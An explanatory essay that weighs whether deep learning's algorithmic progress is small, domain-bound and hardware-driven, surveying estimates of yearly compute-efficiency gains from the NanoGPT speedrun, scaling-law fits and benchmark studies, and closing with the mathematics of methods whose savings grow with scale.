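# Whether deep learning progress is incremental and confined to domains, and how far it resembles Moore's law

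## The argument and the measures that test it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs out of artificial neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a long series of layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or codes that stand for words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple cut-off and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its answers are and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In the debate over deep learning, "algorithm" means how the layers fit together and what rule changes the weights.

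In little more than a decade, deep learning systems have gone from labelling photographs to writing code and solving problems in science. Many people infer that these systems will soon do what they cannot do now. Others answer that this is faith in a trend, like the faith people once had in Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). They add that a trend's reliability depends on what sustains it.

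### The sceptical argument

The sceptical case has four premises:

1. Each advance in learning algorithms is small. Researchers mostly tune and extend methods that already exist.
2. The exponential appearance of progress comes from elsewhere, namely from hardware, networks and data.
3. An algorithmic gain stays in the domain for which its inventors made it. A better Go program does nothing for medical diagnosis.
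4. Nobody can count on the hardware, networks and data to keep growing as they have.

Therefore "it will just get better" is not a safe expectation.

This conclusion denies only that past progress is a sufficient reason to expect more; it does not forecast a halt. The argument depends mostly on its claims about inputs. If inputs drive progress and may stop growing, progress may stop when they do. The small size of each advance adds little support on its own, because a hundred small improvements can add up to a large one. The claim about domains matters even if computing power grows forever, because a sceptic could still hold that each new task starts again from nearly nothing. Showing that algorithms have contributed half of all progress is not enough to refute the argument, because algorithmic research also needs inputs, namely researchers and the computers on which they test their ideas.

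The word "networks" needs sorting out, since it can stand for three things here. The internet is a network, and it matters as the place where developers gather text and pictures, so its contribution belongs under data. Cables and switches link the chips in a data centre and let thousands of them work on one training run, which is a matter of hardware. Neural networks, finally, have themselves grown. A larger neural network needs more arithmetic for every example it sees, so its size is a way of spending computing power, and to list it beside hardware would count the same input twice. (How large a network to build on a given budget is a question of method, and a better answer to it counts as algorithmic.)

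### Who has made it

Some measurements support the claim that algorithms improve in small steps. In 2013 Katja Grace studied progress in six areas, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and machine learning. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarised the results in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017). Improvement was fairly smooth on the scale of years. Chess programs gained about fifty Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of that. Across the areas, Grace found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined gains. Her results therefore support the claim that the steps are small but weaken the claim that hardware produced nearly all the progress. AI Impacts had low confidence in the 50 to 100% figure, and Grace's data end just as deep learning was taking off.

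*Artificial Intelligence Poised to Ride a New Wave*, a survey of the field by the journalist Gary Anthes published in July 2017 in the magazine Communications of the ACM, gives a much lower share for algorithms. In it, Michael Witbrock, a manager at IBM Research, attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's advances to processing power, much of it from graphics processors (chips that can do many multiplications at once). He attributed about 20% to bigger datasets and 10% to better algorithms. Anthes likewise wrote that AI's recent advances owed more to Moore's law than to anything else. Witbrock's estimate is thin evidence, because it is one expert's impression and comes with no explanation of how "advances" could be measured in percentages. The 10% should also be quoted with his further comment that things were changing and that fundamental learning algorithms had become the main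 driver.

Anthes also reports an estimate of the growth in hardware from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton estimated that AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, used 10,000 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, the chess machine of twenty years earlier. That is a doubling about every eighteen months. Doubling every two years would have given a thousandfold increase, so the remaining factor of ten came from something besides denser chips, presumably larger or more specialised machines.

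In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, listed "exponentialism" as one of the sins. He used the term for the assumption that a run of doublings will continue. Brooks had once used the growth of iPod storage to impress sponsors. An iPod costing $400 or less held 10 gigabytes of music in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If that trend had continued, a buyer in 2017 would have had 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Growth slowed sharply once the memory could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos. Exponential growth can end, Brooks wrote, when it reaches a physical limit or when there is no longer an economic reason for it.

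Brooks called deep learning's success "an isolated event" that was thirty years in the making. He thought more such events might come, but that no law determined how often. He also took a strong view of how far progress was confined to domains, holding that every new problem required special-purpose code, its own training data and "a custom learning structure". That describes many systems of 2017 well enough, but Anthes's article of the same year included an exception. Google had built a translation system that applied what it learned from one language pair to another and could translate between pairs it had never encountered. In a later blog post, Brooks called generative AI and humanoid robots the current two "maelstroms of hype".

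In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science turns exponentially growing resources into only linear progress. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, but Chollet judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. His explanation was that early researchers make the easy discoveries, so later researchers have to work harder for smaller advances.

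Chollet simulated this with a field of a hundred possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and pick the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. Averaged over a hundred runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. If the return on effort keeps shrinking by some factor, resources must grow by that factor to keep progress steady.

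The essay then turns to an AI that does research on AI and rewrites itself with the results. Suppose each discovery is worth less than the one before by a factor *a* greater than 1, so that the *n*th is worth K/aⁿ. However long the research goes on, the sum of all discoveries then stays below a fixed ceiling, M. The AI works faster the more it has discovered, but since its knowledge has a ceiling, so has its speed. If the first discovery took time T, and each unit of knowledge speeds up the work by a factor *s*, later discoveries take about T/(sM) each. Progress per unit of time is the value of a discovery divided by the time it takes:

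(K/aⁿ) ÷ (T/(sM)) = sMK / (T·aⁿ)

Everything on the right is constant except aⁿ, which grows without limit, so progress dies away unless somebody supplies exponentially more computing power.

The simulation's result depends mostly on its assumptions. The pool of discoveries is finite, and Chollet chose uniform random values for impact and effort for lack of data. Even with these assumptions, the simulation gives doubtful support to an exponential decline. Such a decline would need a constant ratio between one researcher and the next, but the drop from 801 to 310 is 2.6-fold and the drop from 310 to 246 is only 1.3-fold. Chollet also granted that progress could be exponential at the start of the curve if enough big discoveries remain, and the start may be all that matters for a forecast about AI over the next few years. In an interview, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*,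 Chollet gave another argument against exponential progress, which does not depend on a finite pool. Chollet said that self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck.

### The rival view

The opposing case has premises of its own:

1. Algorithmic gains multiply. Each new saving applies on top of all the earlier ones.
2. A gain in the general method reaches many tasks at once, because developers now build one system for many tasks.
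3. AI systems do part of the research that finds the next gains, so better systems bring faster gains.

Therefore capability can go on growing fast even if hardware slows down, and its growth may accelerate.

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, defends a version of the claim about general methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that modern AI may look from afar like older software, with a separate technique for each capability, but argues that these techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, an improvement to that process improves everything that rests on it, and the field no longer works the way Brooks describes, with a custom structure for each domain.

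When people say that gains "compound," they mean either multiplication or feedback. Suppose researchers find twelve improvements in a year, and each lets the same budget go 10% further. Together they make it go 1.1¹² times as far, or about 3.1 times. Another twelve the next year would bring the total to nearly tenfold. This growth is exponential, even though each step is small and no machine does any research. Feedback occurs only if the improved systems raise the rate at which improvements arrive.

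Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI progress feeds back on itself. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and treats overall capability as training compute times the accumulated "compute multipliers" that researchers find. As AI speeds up researchers, they find multipliers faster, which improves the AI systems and speeds up the researchers further. Cotra accepts much of what Chollet says about diminishing returns. Each multiplier takes more work to find than the last, and because researchers also need computing power for experiments, their labour must speed up by far more than the progress it is supposed to produce. Cotra and Chollet disagree about whether research effort can grow faster than the difficulty. In Chollet's model it cannot, because the AI's speed has a ceiling, but Cotra thinks that AI labour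 may grow fast enough.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) also offers a new version of the older suspicion that hardware is the real cause of progress. Witbrock credited the computers that train the models, whereas Tadepalli credits those on which researchers test ideas. METR had attributed about 80% of a recent speed-up at the AI company Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that this share falls below half after allowing for the extra experimental computing power that the company would have had reason to buy.

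### The measures

Testing these claims requires measuring what goes into a model and what comes out. The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good answers or completed work. Models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code in this second stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

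Loss is the usual measure of pretraining. Researchers hold back some text from training, have the model predict it piece by piece, and record the probability it gave to each piece that came next. The loss on a piece is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the model gave the correct piece a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The average over all the pieces is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Small differences in loss can matter a good deal. OpenAI tests its models on held-out material from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

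Loss does not capture progress from the reinforcement learning stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in between came from later training and the move to models that reason at length before they answer. He adds that loss scores from different companies are hard to compare because they vary with the data and with how each developer splits text into tokens.

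A benchmark scores a finished model on a fixed set of tasks, but it can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. A bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, and two very good models can both score close to 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore combine many benchmarks statistically. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version. These scores can rise even when pretraining loss barely changes. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

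Words like "exponential" and "linear" pose a deeper problem for both sides, because they describe the shape of a curve, which depends on the units of the vertical axis. A difference of one degree Celsius is the same anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so nobody can say that one model's lead over its predecessor is twice another's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three but not the fourth. Chollet's impression that physics has progressed linearly is not based on any unit of measurement.

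One way round the problem is to measure improvements in computing power, which does have a natural unit. It starts from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to training compute, model size or amount of data. A common form is

loss = E + A/Cᵇ

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and researchers fit A and b to their experiments. If b is 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and the next 11% costs ten times as much again. Exponential input for steady output is just the pattern that Chollet described.

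A better method shifts the curve, so that a model reaches the same performance with less compute. The factor saved is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI multiplies this factor by training compute to get effective compute, the amount that the old methods would have needed to match the new model. The comparison requires only that two models perform equally well, not a measure of how much better one is than another, so Lewis's objection has less force against it. The result still depends on the choice of test, and the calculation is simplest when a method saves the same factor at every scale, which is not always the case. The gain measures algorithmic progress if the data stay fixed, and software progress, a broader term, if better data also contribute.

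Suppose that a company trains a new model with ten times the compute of its last one, by methods that are three times as efficient. Effective compute has grown 10 × 3 = 30 times. How much of that is due to hardware? Taking each factor away in turn gives no sensible answer. Without the better methods the figure would be 10, a loss of 20; without the extra compute it would be 3, a loss of 27; and 20 and 27 add up to more than the whole. Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition:

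log 30 = log 10 + log 3 = 1 + 0.477 = 1.477

Compute accounts for 1/1.477 of the growth, or about 68%, and efficiency for 0.477/1.477, or about 32%. The shares are the same whatever the base of the logarithm. They don't show what caused the growth. If the company found its better methods only because it had enough computing power to run many experiments, computing power also contributed to the 32%.

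On this reading, Witbrock's percentages can be converted into growth factors. Hinton's 10,000-fold increase over twenty years is a hundredfold per decade at a steady rate. If that hundredfold increase in computing power accounted for two-thirds of the progress, total growth was a thousandfold, and the 10% credited to algorithms was worth one doubling in ten years. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much higher recent guess for algorithmic progress, perhaps 60% or 80% of the total.

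## How small the steps are and how fast they add up

When people call progress in learning algorithms "incremental", they may mean that each improvement is small, that the total grows slowly, or that the curve is smooth. The sceptical argument depends on the total growing slowly, because only then must hardware and data account for nearly all of the exponential growth. Sceptics usually support this claim by pointing out that each improvement is small.

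Suppose, however, that a research team makes training 1% more efficient every week. After a year, the same computing budget goes

1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68

times as far. At that pace efficiency doubles about every sixteen months, and after ten years the budget goes 177 times as far. If each week's work added 1% of the starting efficiency instead of multiplying the earlier gains, the factor would be 1.52 after one year and only 6.2 after ten.

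If each step raises efficiency by a fraction *g*, then *n* steps multiply it by (1 + *g*)ⁿ, so the rate of progress depends on how often the steps come as well as how large they are. A field that doubles its efficiency in a single step once every ten years improves by an average of only 7% a year.

How smooth the curve looks is also separate from how fast it rises. If the team held back its findings and released them together every December, the curve would look like a staircase, but the yearly factor would still be 1.68.

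### The size of the steps

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compares six fields in which the steps were small but the pace varied widely. In competitions for programs that solve satisfiability problems, which involve finding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, performance rose by 5 to 15% a year. Even at 15%, doubling takes five years. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which certain quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year.

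Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report that commercial software for mixed integer programming doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, with the hardware held fixed. The total speedup was nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law over the same period. They caution that the head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

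Grace's more general worry was that the problems people notice and measure may be the ones on which progress is unusually fast, so figures like these probably describe the high end. Sherry and Thompson's survey of more than a hundred families of algorithms also suggests this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that, on problems of moderate size, 30 to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others stagnated.

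The examples so far come from outside deep learning, which was Hernandez and Brown's main subject. Their benchmark was AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of interest in 2012. Their copy of it put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They then trained later networks from public code and counted the arithmetic each one needed to match that score. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, a halving every sixteen months. Moore's law would give an elevenfold improvement over the same seven years. The gain was almost exactly what the imaginary team improving by 1% a week would achieve.

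Five networks set new records for efficiency along the way:

| Network | Gain since AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 1.8× |

These steps are large, since the average one more than doubles efficiency. But each network combines several ideas, so the steps are smaller when counted by idea rather than by published network. ShuffleNet, for example, uses sparser connections between layers, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Hernandez and Brown could not divide the gain among these ideas with any precision.

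The 44-fold figure also depends on how it was measured. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and had training stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed the training schedule to stop many networks from reaching the target at the same moment, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. On translation they found a much faster improvement, 61-fold in three years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes the method more generally for being sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. Hernandez and Brown, however, thought their figure understated progress, because it measured only the reduction in compute needed for an existing ability and did not count the ideas that had made the ability possible.

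The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, gives a much finer record. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The model may use about 124 million parameters (weights), as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants may change the architecture and the training procedure but not the data, and the organisers keep the code and training curves of every record.

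METR (2026) reports that between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. That averages about 4.6% per record. METR also graded the records by depth. "Shallow" records use a new software library or adjust a setting, and "moderate" ones adapt a known technique in a way that takes expertise. Together these two grades produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas.

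METR's breakdown by origin is just as lopsided. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and new inventions gave 1.6. This is good evidence for the sceptical premise that researchers mostly tune and extend what they have. Still, one of the early records introduced Muon, a new rule for updating the weights, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. The list omits failed ideas, so it doesn't show how much work a typical gain of 4.6% took.

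Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that the vast majority of records in the contest's medium track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, beat the previous record by only a modest factor. Gundlach also checked whether the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic or just from keeping the chips busier. Over the life of the small track, everything other than reduced arithmetic contributed a factor of only 1.1, so nearly all of the speed-up is compute-equivalent gain.

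A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but that rate exaggerates the pace of discovery. The contestants started from a 2019-style model, and the first twenty records mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already published. Gundlach therefore uses the contest to measure what the field has learned since 2019 about training this kind of model. A gain of roughly 30-fold over seven years is 1.6-fold a year. METR notes that Parker Whitfill found a similar rate in a separate analysis.

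Andrej Karpathy, whose code was the starting point for the contest, has made a comparable calculation in dollars. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware. If the price of an arithmetic operation fell about tenfold, as Gundlach estimates for 2019 to 2024, the remaining gain is 60-fold, or a factor of 1.8 a year, and some of that is due to better data.

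Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, does not expect some of the tricks for tiny models to work on larger ones, and Gundlach suspects that contestants have over-fitted their methods to the contest. But when Gundlach compared training curves for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller than at 124 million.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by Magic, a company that builds coding models, describes the same kind of accumulation at a larger scale. Magic reports that its pretraining recipe is now more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). It matched one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. Magic began with "a few big bets", but says its progress ended up as the "multiplicative result of tens of changes" to the architecture,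 the training method and the data. If thirty changes together produced a tenfold gain, each improved efficiency by about 8% on average. Magic also found that many improvements from the speedrun failed on big models, which supports Jordan's caution.

Tests of individual refinements find gains of similar size. Gundlach and colleagues tested five that became standard in language models, including a better way to encode each word's position and a smoother schedule for the size of the weight updates. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), all five together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5, so the average gain was at most about 8% each.

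Most advances are small, but several of the most valuable have been much larger. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho lists estimated gains of five- to thirtyfold from individual techniques that developers apply after pretraining. The first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. The change from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer was also a large step.

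### How smooth the curve is

Many of these curves look smooth at a coarse enough scale, although Grace's curve for chess programs was less smooth in its last five years. Part of the smoothness comes from averaging. The mixed integer programming benchmark adds up the time spent on 1,892 problems, so a breakthrough on a few dozen of them barely changes the total.

Over short periods, progress comes in bursts. NanoGPT speedrun contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, but the record stayed near 3 minutes until July. It then fell by another 20% in three months, according to one contributor's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Gundlach and colleagues conclude in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that progress in language models has also been more punctuated than a smooth exponential suggests. The pace has changed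 even on the broadest measures. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

For a forecaster, how much progress depends on a few large steps matters more than the size of the typical step. A few failures will hardly affect a trend made up of a hundred small gains from many independent people, but if a trend depends on one large idea every few years, a long gap between ideas is enough to end it, and such a gap is hard to predict from the past curve.

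### Estimates of the yearly rate

Most estimates of the total come from statistics on existing models. Ho and colleagues published the most influential one in 2024. They collected the test losses of more than 400 language models on two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they also had the size, the amount of training data and the publication date.

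They started from a scaling law with separate terms for size and data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the floor. The two fractions represent the error that comes from a model's being too small and from its having seen too little. Ho and colleagues then added time. They assumed that better methods make every parameter and every piece of data count for more each year, so that a model published in year Y performs as if it had

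N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)) data,

where Y₀ is a reference year. They chose the constants that best fitted the 231 losses. If newer models beat older ones of the same size that learned from the same amount of data, the fit gives positive values for a and b.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The best fit put a + b at about 0.99 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 2.7-fold every year, or by half every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 variants of the formula. The ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The conference version, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. At those limits, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 64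 or 1.5 a year, so the often-quoted figure of eight months is the middle of a very broad range.

The formula assumes steady exponential progress, so its good fit cannot show that progress was steady. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the rate changed once, trying various dates between 2016 and 2020. Progress was usually only marginally faster after the chosen date, but they had too little data to rule out a modest change in the rate. They also warned against extending the trend too far. It implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, so they measured what this debate calls software progress.

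Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious objection. The formula assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithms in a given year, but some have better methods than others, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use with their methods in mind.

To see why this matters, take a simplified version in which only data count and the floor is zero:

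ln(loss) = constant − β ln D − c(Y − Y₀)

The term c is how much the logarithm of the loss falls each year beyond what the amount of data explains. The rate of algorithmic progress is c/β, because dividing by β converts a fall in loss into the amount of extra data that would have had the same effect. If β is estimated too low, extra data seem to barely reduce the loss, so a small yearly improvement looks equivalent to a huge amount of data.

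β will come out too low if laboratories with weaker algorithms make up for it with more data. Their models have large datasets but mediocre losses, and the fit wrongly concludes that data do little. The error runs the other way if the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms, because the fit then gives data the credit for both. Whitfill simulated the two cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality, the method found 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5 it found 93%.

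Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but Whitfill offers one clue. In experiments that vary the data and hold the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference means their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, has since called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

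A ninth of 0.99 is 0.11, or about 12% a year. That is well below the pace of Moore's law, so it would make the premise that total progress is slow true. But the correction probably goes too far. Whitfill calls it a first pass and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Direct measurements are also evidence against such a low rate. At 12% a year, efficiency would roughly double in seven years, whereas speedrun contestants raised it about 30-fold over 2019 methods with the same data and chips. In separate experiments, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs and estimated a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.6 times a year, for models that use about 10¹⁸ operations. Selection may explain part of the difference between 1.6 and 2.7, but it is very unlikely to bring the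 rate down to 1.12.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Using the combined benchmark scale from their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated how much a family of models gains from each increase in training compute. They then converted later models' progress into the compute that would have produced the same improvement. This gave about sixfold a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 depending on the family. A different regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons of models with similar scores gave a central value of 10-fold, with single comparisons ranging from 2 to 400.

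In December 2025 Aaron Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls once one model has reached it. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low training compute and took the slope as the rate of decline. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was close to 60-fold. Scher's own estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

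A trend line drawn through only a few points can be badly wrong. For one of Scher's levels, the line gave a factor of 30,000 a year. In an example from Anson Ho's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, another company's model, and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A factor of five a month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million, a year. Nobody believes that methods improved that much, and the gap was so large because Grok 4 had used a great deal of compute for its level.

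After weighing these results, Anson Ho's best guess is an improvement of about tenfold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He doubts most of the individual numbers but thinks it unlikely that such different approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model took about as much compute to train but does substantially better on a well-known multiple-choice exam, from which he derives an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

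| Source | Published | What later models had to match | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 2026 | loss of a small language model, same data | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2024 | loss of language models | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2025 | combined benchmark score | 6 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | 2026 | capability in general (best guess) | 10 |
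| Aaron Scher | 2025 | benchmark score that another model had already reached | 16 to 60 |

Every figure in the table is above 1.4 times a year, the rate of a doubling every two years, so even the lowest contradicts the claim that algorithmic gains are small in total. The size of the total depends on which estimate is right. Over a decade, 1.6 times a year compounds to about 110-fold, and tenfold a year to ten-billion-fold.

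### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates agree closely but may not support one another, because they describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar figures: the halving time of eight months; a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold improvement a year (a halving time of six months); and a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models after allowing for cheaper hardware (seven and a half months). But a method can make a finished model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similar rates for training and running models as mutual support and pools them into a single baseline, which is reasonable only if the same kinds of improvement produce both rates.

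Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, which can have a large effect even when the two models being compared stay the same. Magic's recipe needs 21 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro's to reach the same loss on recent mathematics papers, 48 times less on private computer code, and 127 times less on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic chose its training data to favour coding and AI research and gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Any single number for the recipe's efficiency would therefore depend on which abilities are counted.

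Benchmarks generally show faster progress than loss on ordinary text. Developers aim their later training at the skills that benchmarks measure, whereas the 2024 estimate deliberately covers only pretraining. Only part of the extra progress is real, since some of it comes from training for the tests themselves. Anson Ho thinks that optimising for benchmarks inflates the estimates only slightly, because models can apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

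Reasoning models also make training efficiency harder to estimate, because they reach higher scores partly by spending more compute on each answer. An estimate that counts only training compute attributes the whole improvement to more efficient training. The compute used in later training is also mostly secret, and Anson Ho points out that there are too few public figures to work out how efficiency in that stage has changed.

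Scher's figures are the highest mainly because catching up is easier than leading. A company that is behind can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This saves its developers most of the compute, and the compute that went into the stronger model is usually not counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. Such savings matter a great deal for predicting how soon a dangerous ability will become cheap. They are much less useful for judging how far better methods improve the best models, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Scher also drew this distinction, and offered the range of 16 to 60 as a measure of catch-up only.

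Part of the gap comes from data, which the speedrun keeps fixed and most of the other estimates do not. Gundlach estimates that counting better data, and better use of data, would raise the rate at the scale of GPT-2 from 1.6 to about 2.2 times a year. That is fairly close to the 2024 estimate of 2.7, before any correction for selection.

The models also differ in scale. Gundlach's 1.6 comes from models that eight chips can train in minutes, while the higher figures come from commercial models that take many thousands of times as much compute. This would not matter if every method saved the same factor of compute at every scale. But Anson Ho has trouble reconciling the high figures with what developers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two models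 do not look that different in their basic design.

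## Improvements whose benefit grows with computing power

Measured efficiency may keep rising partly because some methods save a larger factor of compute on big models than on small ones. If developers adopt such a method and keep building bigger models, measured efficiency will go on rising for years, even if nobody has another good idea.

### How a saving can grow

The argument is easiest to follow without the floor in the scaling law, because the floor depends on the data and not on the method. What remains is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Suppose it falls as aC^(−α) with an old method and as bC^(−β) with a new one, where β is larger than α. An old-style model trained with compute C has a reducible loss of aC^(−α). The new method matches it with a different budget, C′, such that

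bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

and the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β were equal, the last exponent would be zero and the new method would save the same factor at every scale. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the two methods would appear as parallel lines. Because β is larger, the lines spread apart and the gain grows with C.

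Take α = 0.05 and β = 0.06. To halve the reducible loss, the old method needs a million times as much compute, since 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. The new method needs only 100,000 times as much, since 100,000^0.06 is also about 2. The gain is therefore ten times larger after the halving than before it, so a method that once saved a factor of 3 now saves a factor of 30 with no new idea. The formula agrees: 1 − 0.05/0.06 is 1/6, and a million to the power of 1/6 is 10. (Here C is the old method's budget. If the new method's own budget grows a millionfold, the exponent is β/α − 1, or 0.2, and the gain grows about sixteenfold.)

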